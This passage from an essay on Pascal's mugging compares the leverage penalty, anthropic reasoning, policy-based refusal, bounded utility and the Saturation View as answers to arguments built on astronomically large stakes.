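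A commenter offered a lottery as a counterexample. If a computer draws a whole number between 0 and 10^(10^27), the commenter argued, the probability that it draws 3 is surely about 1/10^(10^27). Mennen agreed that this follows mathematically from a perfectly uniform distribution, but replied that any real machine might be broken or rigged, and that a faulty machine is much more likely to output a small number like 3 than a typical number with 10^27 digits.

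Mennen is less convincing when he claims to have found Yudkowsky's real reason for refusing. He reads Yudkowsky's nervousness about paying at odds of 10^9/3↑↑↑3 as an admission that Yudkowsky's utility is bounded, since an agent with linear utility would pay without hesitation. But the opening summary of *Pascal's Muggle* calls the trouble "an odd mental state", and Yudkowsky's own character also pays after the sky opens. Yudkowsky may simply have disliked claiming to be that certain while looking at a hole in the sky.

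### The argument from copies

These objections would not apply to an ideal agent that really had a leverage prior and used it consistently. Mennen's argument against such an agent relies on updateless decision theory, the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it made any observations.

Write N for 3↑↑↑3, and suppose there are N copies of you. A Matrix Lord, disguised as an ordinary human and offering no evidence, will approach exactly one of them and will kill all the others if that copy refuses to pay five dollars. None of the others will experience or hallucinate anything similar. The leverage penalty comes from the 1/N probability that you are the copy he approaches. An updateless agent doesn't use that probability, because it is choosing for all the copies at once, and under this hypothesis one of them is certain to meet the Matrix Lord. The hypothesis is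 very unlikely, but its probability can't be as low as 1/N, so a policy of paying looks well worth five dollars.

A commenter pointed out that Mennen had left out the cost of the policy in other worlds. There might also be N copies and no Matrix Lords, only the usual few impostors. If one copy in 10^10 meets an impostor, a policy of paying costs five dollars times N/10^10. N cancels because it appears in both the benefit and the cost, so the decision depends on how much more likely the world of impostors is than the world with a Matrix Lord.

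Suppose, for illustration, that a life is worth ten million dollars, or two million times the mugger's fee, and that the world with the real Matrix Lord is 10^30 times less likely. The expected benefit is then proportional to 2 × 10^6 × 10^-30 = 2 × 10^-24, and the cost to 10^-10, so the agent should refuse. The commenter noted that the answer may change if the mugging includes a hole in the sky, because very few impostors can manage that. The policy calculation therefore gives roughly the behaviour that the leverage penalty was designed to produce, in which the agent's decision depends on the evidence and not on the size of the mugger's number.

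Mennen replied that the commenter looked to be right and promised a follow-up.

### A verdict that keeps flipping

In the follow-up, Mennen grants that the comparison with impostors seems to support a leverage prior. But if it's fair to add a world of impostors, it's also fair to add a larger world with more Matrix Lords. Suppose there are N² copies, N of them meet a Matrix Lord, each Matrix Lord controls the fates of N others, and there are no impostors. "N squared" takes only a few more bits to specify than N, so this world is only modestly less probable, while the number of lives at stake has grown by a factor of 3↑↑↑3. The agent should now pay. The defender of the leverage prior can answer with N² copies and nothing but impostors, and so on:

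| World added to the calculation | Effect of a policy of paying | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| N copies, one meets a Matrix Lord | Saves about N lives | Pay |
| N copies, impostors only | Loses $5 about N/10^10 times, in a much likelier world | Refuse |
| N² copies, N meet Matrix Lords | Saves about N² lives | Pay |
| N² copies, impostors only | Loses $5 about N²/10^10 times, in a much likelier world | Refuse |
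| N³ copies, N² meet Matrix Lords | Saves about N³ lives | Pay |

Mennen compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals 0 or 1. Grouped as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, it looks like 0. Grouped as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …, it looks like 1. In fact it has no sum, and neither does the expected utility of paying the mugger. (The mugger's series is worse behaved, since its terms also grow.)

In 2017, Mennen argued that linear utility implies people should pay, and that they obviously shouldn't. Some readers accepted the implication and decided that perhaps they should pay. Mennen now thinks linear utility implies neither paying nor refusing, because the answer depends on which hypothesis gets "the last word". He had tried to avoid the convergence problem by considering only a few salient outcomes, and he calls that a mistake.

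A commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* doubted that Yudkowsky's combined penalties would make the sums converge. He imagined a Matrix Lord who runs simulated civilizations one after another and makes an offer to a few people in each. For five dollars, the Matrix Lord will keep one dust speck out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets such an offer, which isn't nearly rare enough to cancel out a googolplex. Hanson's counting argument limits how many people can decide someone else's fate, but not how many can have a trivial effect on someone's eye.

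### Two ways to count oneself

Defenders of the leverage penalty might object to choosing a policy for all the copies, because the penalty is about a single person's chance of being the special one. Mennen shows that the same problem arises when the question is about that person's chance, and that the answer depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is disputed.

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) sets out the two main positions. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer keeps the ordinary probability of each possible world and reasons as if randomly selected from the observers who exist in that world and belong to some reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, an observer reasons as if randomly selected from all the observers who might exist, which makes worlds with more observers more probable.

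In Mennen's example, a world has either one person or two, with equal probability, and everyone who exists can bet on which. Self-indication gives the two-person world a probability of 2/3, because that world contains two of the three possible observers, while self-sampling leaves the probability at 1/2.

Suppose each person can stake s dollars to win one dollar if there are two people. If utility adds up across people, winning counts twice because both of them win. The expected total is ½ × 2 × 1 − ½ × s, which is positive whenever s is below 2. So someone with linear utility should bet on the two-person world at odds of up to 2:1, the same odds that follow from the self-indication assumption. Armstrong gets the same result without assigning any anthropic probabilities. He uses a coupon that pays £1 if a coin landed tails and created two people instead of one. An agent that cares about total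 welfare will pay up to £2/3 for it, while one that cares about the average welfare of the people the coin creates will pay only £1/2, which matches self-sampling.

The self-sampling assumption makes the leverage penalty work. In each of Mennen's worlds with Matrix Lords, only about one copy in N meets a Lord, whether there are N copies or N³. With a suitable reference class, the probability that the mugger is honest therefore stays around 1/N whatever worlds one adds. But these probabilities suit an agent who averages over people, while the penalty was meant to defend utility linear in the number of people.

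Under self-indication, the probability that the mugger is honest is the expected number of people who meet honest muggers divided by the expected number who meet any mugger. Adding the worlds in the table one at a time makes this fraction jump back and forth between roughly 1/N and a far larger value. With all the worlds included, both expected numbers are infinite and the fraction is undefined. Armstrong also notes that self-indication fails when the expected number of observers is infinite. His decision theory still works with infinitely many observers if utilities are bounded, and bounding utilities is the remedy Mennen prefers anyway.

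This argument is better than the original because it doesn't need a clever hypothesis that avoids the penalty, and it explains why the penalty looked so reasonable. When all the worlds being compared have the same number of people, self-indication and the policy calculation both give the same result as the penalty.

### A finite amount of reality

Mennen allows one exception, which applies if there is a finite measure over the universe, meaning a way to weight every part of it so that the weights add up to 1. Utility could then be linear in the weight of experiences instead of their number. As long as no single experience is infinitely good, total utility is bounded and every expected utility converges.

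An agent like this has an unusual view of the mugger. Suppose it thinks its own weight is 10^-100, and the mugger claims to control minds that together weigh 3↑↑↑3 times as much as the agent. The total can't exceed 1, so the mugger can be right only if the agent's weight is at most 1/3↑↑↑3. He is really claiming that the agent is much smaller than it thought. At most, he controls 10^100 times what the agent took its own weight to be, and naming a larger number can't raise this. Mennen says the agent will refuse if it gives the claim a probability below 10^-100. (Strictly, the probability has to be a few million times lower than that, since five dollars is worth much less than a life.)

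This is very close to Yudkowsky's "magical reality fluid", and Mennen borrows the term. For a universe with a K-bit program and N elements, all of them people, Yudkowsky multiplies the universe's share of 2^-K by a 1/N chance of being the person at the button, and then by N lives. Mennen would count N lives at a weight of 2^-K/N each. Both calculations give 2^-K, so an agent that maximises expected utility will act the same way whether the division by N is in the probabilities, as in Yudkowsky's version, or in the values, as in Mennen's.

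They disagree about whether this still counts as linear utility in the original sense. Within one universe it does, since saving twice as many people is twice as good. Across universes, a larger population means each person has a smaller share, so a world of 3↑↑↑3 people needn't be worth more than a world of ten. The mugger's argument fails because 3↑↑↑3 lives are no longer worth 3↑↑↑3 times one ordinary life. But the measure doesn't help with Mennen's gamble on 10^100 lives. If both futures are possible in the same universe and each person has the same share, linear utility still favours the gamble. Mennen still rejects linearity for reasons like this one.

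He also doubts that the measure exists, and he certainly wouldn't give its existence a probability of 1, so people still have to decide what they want if it doesn't exist. Yudkowsky didn't claim that it exists either. A commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* objected that it was odd to draw conclusions about the universe from intuitions about saving 3↑↑↑3 people. Yudkowsky replied that his only constraint was convergence, and that reality might plausibly have to converge too.

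The measure could instead describe what someone cares about. Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* had laid out both options. Either some possible worlds are more real than others, or all of them are real and probabilities represent "how much I care about each world". The second option seems wrong to Mennen, who sees no reason to care more about an experience in one place than in another if there isn't really more of it there. A commenter answered that nobody can care equally about infinitely many places, so having preferences at all seems to require something like a measure. Another compared this to the reason for not treating a city's traffic lights as a mind, even though a sufficiently complicated program could interpret them as one. On this view, a measure can be natural without being physically real. Mennen agreed that this was a good point but said that an infinite universe that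 is the same everywhere might not have a natural finite measure, because no location in it would be easier to single out than any other.

### Refusing as a policy

Two days after Mennen's first essay, Zvi Mowshowitz replied to both him and Yudkowsky in *Pascal's Muggle Pays*. Mowshowitz calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack" and says people adopted it because they took their utility function as given and so had to adjust the probabilities. He wouldn't pay the mugger in the alley, though he thinks the chance of a real Matrix Lord is far higher than the penalty allows. He would pay once the sky opened. He would still think he was probably dreaming or hypnotized, but it would have become much harder to profit by fooling him.

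Mowshowitz reasons that a person choosing what to do in the alley is also choosing a general rule, and that other people respond to the rule. Robbers carry guns instead of bananas because people hand over their wallets at gunpoint. An ordinary con man gains five dollars by lying, and so does everyone else who learns that the lie works. Tearing open the sky costs more than five dollars, so paying someone who does it doesn't attract imitators. Mowshowitz treats 3↑↑↑3 and 3↑↑↑↑3 alike if the only evidence for the number is that someone said it. If the numbers can be checked, as with 2,000 and 20,000 birds, he is happy to care more about the larger one. He keeps a milder form of the leverage penalty because people who seem to have enormous leverage are usually mistaken.

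The main objection in the comments was that these considerations all concern the ordinary world. Without a leverage penalty, the slight chance that the mugger is honest outweighs the losses to any number of con men, so an agent with linear utility should accept being cheated constantly. Mowshowitz answered that his rule also governs similar decisions in other worlds, including those of the people he might save. If the Matrix Lords' ancestors had spent their time mugging one another with such stories, they might never have built the Matrix. But this only puts large numbers on both sides, and Mennen's follow-up shows that doing so settles little.

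Mowshowitz's other answer was that his probability is that low before he meets a mugger. Hearing the claim raises it to something he could write with a single up-arrow (an ordinary exponent), and seeing the sky open raises it again, but he keeps the decision rule he chose beforehand. This conflicts with Mennen's point about calibration. Mowshowitz put the chance that somebody would try the mugging on him for fun within a year at one in ten or more. If hearing the claim would raise his probability to 10^-30, then it should already be at least 10^-31.

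Another commenter doubted that anyone refuses to pay because of con men. Nobody pretends to be a Matrix Lord, and a person could publish a promise to pay and still never meet a mugger who could reach them for less than five dollars. Someone who worried only about exploitation would look for a compromise, such as paying until the requests became too large or too frequent. Someone who really valued 3↑↑↑3 lives at 3↑↑↑3 times one life would keep paying the frauds until the money ran out, and then desperately try to get more.

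Mowshowitz granted that bounded utility would also solve the problem. He set it aside partly because he thinks his utility shouldn't be very bounded, and partly because he considers the unbounded case important for artificial general intelligence. A commenter asked why, since people with bounded utility would presumably want their AIs to have it too. Mowshowitz replied that an AI should serve more than one person. He favoured coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Even if each person's utility has a low ceiling, he argued, the combined utility of an effectively unlimited group of potential people does not. The commenter answered that people who don't exist yet have little say in how anyone designs an AI, and that present people's preferences already include their concern for them. Adding up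 bounded utilities over a fixed group raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. Removing it requires each possible future person to add the same amount however many others there are, which is the Linear Utility Hypothesis.

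## Bounded utility: arguments, costs and rivals

Mennen takes people's refusal to pay the mugger as direct evidence that their utility is bounded. He restates unbounded utility as a claim about choices. If someone with unbounded utility prefers A to B, then for any probability p, however small, there is an outcome C so good that they would accept B instead of A in return for a probability p of C. If A is keeping five dollars and B is losing them, this person will pay the mugger if he names a large enough prize. So anyone who would refuse no matter how large the prize is has bounded utility. Mennen says that agents with unbounded utility would just pay rather than look for clever reasons to refuse. This is why he thinks Yudkowsky's nervousness about paying reveals that his utility is bounded.

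The argument keeps p fixed while the prize grows, so it works only if the leverage penalty fails. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports that the economist Robert Aumann made a similar argument. If utility were unbounded, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would be good enough to make the gamble better than a long and happy life. According to the paper, this has no force against infinite utilities, since a long and happy life could itself have infinite utility, with nothing preferred to it. That doesn't help with the mugger, because if a life is worth infinitely more than five dollars, any chance of saving even one justifies paying him, and he doesn't need large numbers.

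### How low the ceiling has to be

A very high ceiling isn't enough to justify refusing. If five dollars is worth d and the mugger's story has probability p, his offer is worth at most p times the ceiling, so the ceiling has to be below d/p. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five dollars is worth 10^-3 of a life, because $5,000 would save one elsewhere. Suppose also that the mugger's credibility is 10^-15, as in Mennen's example of the imagined torn sky. The ceiling then has to be below

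10^-3 / 10^-15 = 10^12 lives,

or about ten times the number of humans who have ever lived. With a ceiling of 10^80 lives, the mugger's offer could be worth 10^65 lives, and one should pay. Someone can reject Mennen's gamble on 10^100 lives because utility levels off around there, and still have to pay the mugger.

A ceiling as low as 10^12 also has odd consequences. Under the function K(1 − e^(−n/K)), where n is the number of lives and K is 10^12, a future of 10^13 lives already reaches 99.995% of the ceiling. An agent with this function would prefer 10^13 lives for certain to a gamble with a 99.99% chance of 10^80 lives and a 0.01% chance of extinction. Many people who would never accept Mennen's 90% risk of extinction might accept a 0.01% risk for a gain that large.

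However, the same agent responds sensibly to evidence. If the sky opens and the mugger's credibility rises to one in a thousand, his offer is worth up to a billion lives, and the agent pays. Yudkowsky wanted to behave in much the same way but needed a superupdate to do it. The bounded agent doesn't need one, because it never gave the story an absurdly low probability.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

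Mennen infers that people's utility is bounded from their refusal to be mugged, which assumes that they maximise expected utility. A commenter objected that people don't have utility functions at all and can only try to make their preferences less inconsistent. Mennen agreed that this was an important point he had been ignoring. The commenter still favoured bounded utility, because it makes people more consistent without taking them far from normal behaviour, while unbounded utility would make them agree to be mugged. But this makes bounded utility a recommendation rather than a description of people's preferences, so it has to be weighed against other ways of making those preferences more consistent.

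The main rival to bounded utility is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. One commenter proposed ignoring any set of states whose probability falls below a threshold that depends on how many times the decision will come up. Utility can then remain unbounded. The rule has some appeal because people already ignore much likelier events. Another commenter observed that nobody deciding whether to pay considers the chance that lightning will kill them first.

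However, the rule can make people reverse their own plans. Suppose the threshold is 10^-15, and someone can pay five dollars for a 1.5 × 10^-15 chance of saving 10^30 lives. That chance is above the threshold, so they should pay. Now suppose they will receive the offer only if a coin lands heads, and they must decide beforehand. The chance of saving anyone is now 0.75 × 10^-15, below the threshold, so they should plan to refuse. If the coin does land heads, they will want to change their minds, although they have learned nothing except that the offer is open. The rule therefore violates the independence axiom, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, while bounded utility satisfies it.

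The rule also depends on how finely one describes the world. Any particular sequence of sixty coin flips has a probability of about 10^-18, so ignoring each sequence separately would mean ignoring every possible outcome. Applying the threshold to sets of states avoids this, but then one has to decide which states to group together. Utility is also still unbounded above the threshold, so if a mugger's credibility rises from just below 10^-15 to just above it, the amount one should give him jumps from nothing to everything one owns.

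### What the theorems prove

One commenter thought Mennen had left out the most fundamental reason for a bound. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the usual justification for utility functions, takes probabilities as given and covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage derives the probabilities from preferences too, covers gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and always produces a bounded utility function. The bound comes from a condition called P7, a form of the sure-thing principle. Under that principle, roughly, someone who would prefer an option whatever they learned should prefer it before learning anything. Without P7, utility can be unbounded, but nothing guarantees that the utility function applies to infinite gambles.

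The St. Petersburg lottery shows why the two conflict. As in Russell's lottery W, the prizes double (2, 4, 8, …) as their probabilities halve, so each adds 1 to the expected utility and the total is infinite. Suppose a ticket has just won 1,024 units, and its owner can swap them for a coin flip that gives a new ticket on heads and nothing on tails. The first 3,000 possible prizes alone make the coin flip worth 1,500 units, so the owner should swap. The same is true whatever the ticket won, if one counts enough of the new ticket's possible prizes. By the sure-thing principle, the owner should therefore swap before seeing the prize. But then a 50% chance of a ticket is at least as good as a ticket, which is absurd. With bounded utility, the prizes can't keep doubling, so the problem doesn't arise.

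Mennen knew these arguments and had often used them himself. He said the standard reply is that nobody could come to believe in some of these gambles. If the nth outcome starts with a probability proportional to 1/3^n, no evidence can raise it to 1/2^n for every n. That would require multiplying the later probabilities by unlimited amounts, which no evidence with nonzero probability can do. So perhaps a utility function only needs to work for gambles that someone could believe in. Mennen left the theorems out of his essay because he thought concrete cases would be more convincing.

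Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) considers agents with a complexity prior. It proves that if a computer program can calculate such an agent's utility function, the agent's expected utilities converge if and only if that function is bounded. The proof constructs a sequence of hypotheses whose utilities grow as fast as a certain uncomputable function, and therefore faster than their probabilities can shrink.

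A later version of the argument, in de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), covers agents whose utility depends only on what they perceive. If that utility is also computable and unbounded, the agents can't use expected utility to choose between policies. Utility linear in people doesn't depend only on what the agent perceives, since the mugger's 3↑↑↑3 people are somewhere the agent can't see. De Blanc thought the argument might extend to some other utility functions. He considered a bound on utility perhaps the simplest solution, but also suggested using an uncomputable utility function or excluding some hypotheses.

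A proof that appeared on LessWrong in 2022 doesn't depend on any particular prior, or even on the existence of a utility function. It is easiest to follow with numbers, though. Consider this lottery, in which outcomes become ever better and ever worse:

| Utility | 1 | −2 | 7 | −14 | 31 | −62 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | … |

We can pair the outcomes from the left. The 1 is twice as likely as the −2, so they average 0, as do 7 and −14 and every later pair. A lottery made up entirely of parts worth 0 should be no better than 0. But we can also set the 1 aside and pair the rest. The −2 is twice as likely as the 7, so they average (−2 − 2 + 7)/3 = 1, as do −14 and 31 and every later pair. Every part is now worth 1, so the lottery should be at least as good as 1, which contradicts the first result. To avoid the contradiction, one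 has to bound utility, stop judging lotteries by their parts, or deny that people have preferences about lotteries like this.

One commenter favoured denying such preferences, and suggested that something like a leverage penalty might justify this, because if extremely good outcomes are always improbable enough, nobody's real beliefs will resemble this lottery. The proof's author replied that people's beliefs already do. A universe of 3↑↑↑3 people seems only about 2^1000 times less likely than ours, and the author had never heard anyone seriously argue for being certain that the world isn't gigantic. A leverage penalty doesn't make it improbable that 3↑↑↑3 people exist in ordinary positions, all making similar decisions and "eating 3^^^3 sandwiches". If they do, even ordinary decisions have enormous stakes.

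The commenter conceded some points and wasn't enthusiastic about artificial penalties either, but suspected that the mistake was treating whole universes as outcomes. A person can assign a probability to the shop having milk without being able to assign one to every mathematically possible universe. Mennen seems to be right about the leverage penalty, which runs into the same difficulty with larger worlds that he found in his follow-up. The commenter's suggestion about outcomes may be correct, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to pay the mugger.

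### Recklessness or timidity

Bounded utility has an uncomfortable consequence even when every gamble is finite. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

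Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, every swap is an improvement, so the last ticket is better than the first. Under a timid theory, at some point no prize is large enough to make up for a slightly lower chance of winning. Under a non-transitive theory, every swap is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first.

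Bounded utility makes people timid. If the dying person's utility for n years of life is K(1 − e^(−n/K)), with K set at 10^12 years, they accept thirteen swaps, which gives them a probability of about 98.7% of living 10^13 years, and refuse the fourteenth. They would still refuse if the devil offered 3↑↑↑3 years instead of 10^14, to avoid an additional risk of about one in a thousand. This is strange, but they will probably live for ten trillion happy years, while someone who accepts every swap will almost certainly die that night.

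Wilkinson would rather accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that distributes malaria bednets or to speculative research with a tiny chance of allowing blissful lives to continue indefinitely in the far future. He argues that a large enough payoff makes the research better, however small the chance, because the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. One alternative is to reject transitivity or the idea that a large enough prize can make up for a slightly lower probability. Another is to judge gambles with the same structure differently depending on their scale or on tiny differences in probability. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes make judgements they know they would abandon if they learned more.

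Most of these charges apply to bounded utility. The dying person accepts the thirteenth swap and rejects the fourteenth, although the two have the same structure. The last charge doesn't apply, because an agent that maximises bounded expected utility ranks its options by averaging over everything it might learn. Its ranking may, however, depend on facts about distant galaxies or ancient Egypt, which is a real drawback. But fanaticism has a comparable problem once prizes have no upper limit, since a fanatic still has to say whether the lottery in the table is worth 0 or 1.

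### The Saturation View

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) attempts to justify the ceiling. The theory, which the philosopher William MacAskill developed with Christian Tarsney, starts from the idea that a world of varied, excellent lives is better than one with the same number of copies of a single excellent life, even if each copy is slightly happier than the average person in the varied world.

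The theory arranges all possible types of experience in a landscape, with similar types close together. A good experience adds "intensity" to its own spot and the area nearby, in proportion to how good it is. A bounded function with diminishing returns then converts the total intensity at each spot into value. In a toy version with nine spots, one for each type, the function is x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives a value of 0.5, an intensity of 3 gives 0.75, and the value always stays below 1. Experiences of a single type can affect at most six of the nine spots, so a world with only one type is always worth less than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

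Since total value has a ceiling, a guaranteed outcome B is better than any gamble whose chance of success is below V(B)/V_max, if failure is worth 0. Under this theory, one should stop swapping tickets when the only way to get ten times as much welfare is to add experiences very similar to ones that already exist in abundance. This stopping point is less arbitrary than a chosen value for K. The theory also makes the ranking of human options depend less on distant populations. If aliens' experiences are unlike any that humans could create, they have no effect on how humans should rank their options.

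But the theory probably wouldn't stop anyone from paying the mugger, because the high limits that make it behave like ordinary addition in ordinary cases also make the mugger's offer worth taking. MacAskill suggests that getting close to the ceiling would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. To illustrate slow saturation, he imagines that getting halfway to the limit for a single type takes trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas. Together, these figures put the ceiling at around 10^24 × 10^36 = 10^60 good experiences. Even if a life contains a billion of them, that is 10^51 lives, far above the ceiling of 10^12 lives needed to refuse at a credibility of 10^-15.

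One reader asked why value should have a ceiling, when a logarithm also gives diminishing returns but grows without limit. The reader thought a new happy person should always add something, however many similar people exist. The Saturation View agrees for a finite world, although the amount added becomes tiny. A logarithm would be enough to reject Mennen's gamble on 10^100 lives, since it values 10^102 lives only 2% more than 10^100. It doesn't help against the mugger, because the logarithm of 3↑↑↑3 is roughly a tower of trillions of 3s, one level shorter than the original. Any unbounded function has the same weakness if the mugger can name a large enough number.

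Another reader objected that a single M&M could matter more than perfect bliss for any number of people if nobody had ever tasted anything like it and that kind of bliss was already common. A high enough limit would restrict this to worlds with astronomical numbers of near-copies but would not rule it out.

MacAskill regards suffering as the most serious problem for bounded utility. If the badness of suffering also levels off, then in a world that already contains enough of it, adding any amount of similar suffering could be worthwhile for the sake of one barely happy life. He argues that any theory that maximises expected value and limits how bad things can get has a similar problem. One could instead cap only the value of good things and let the badness of suffering add up without limit, but then a mugger who threatened to torture 3↑↑↑3 people, instead of offering to save them, would be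 as hard to refuse as before.
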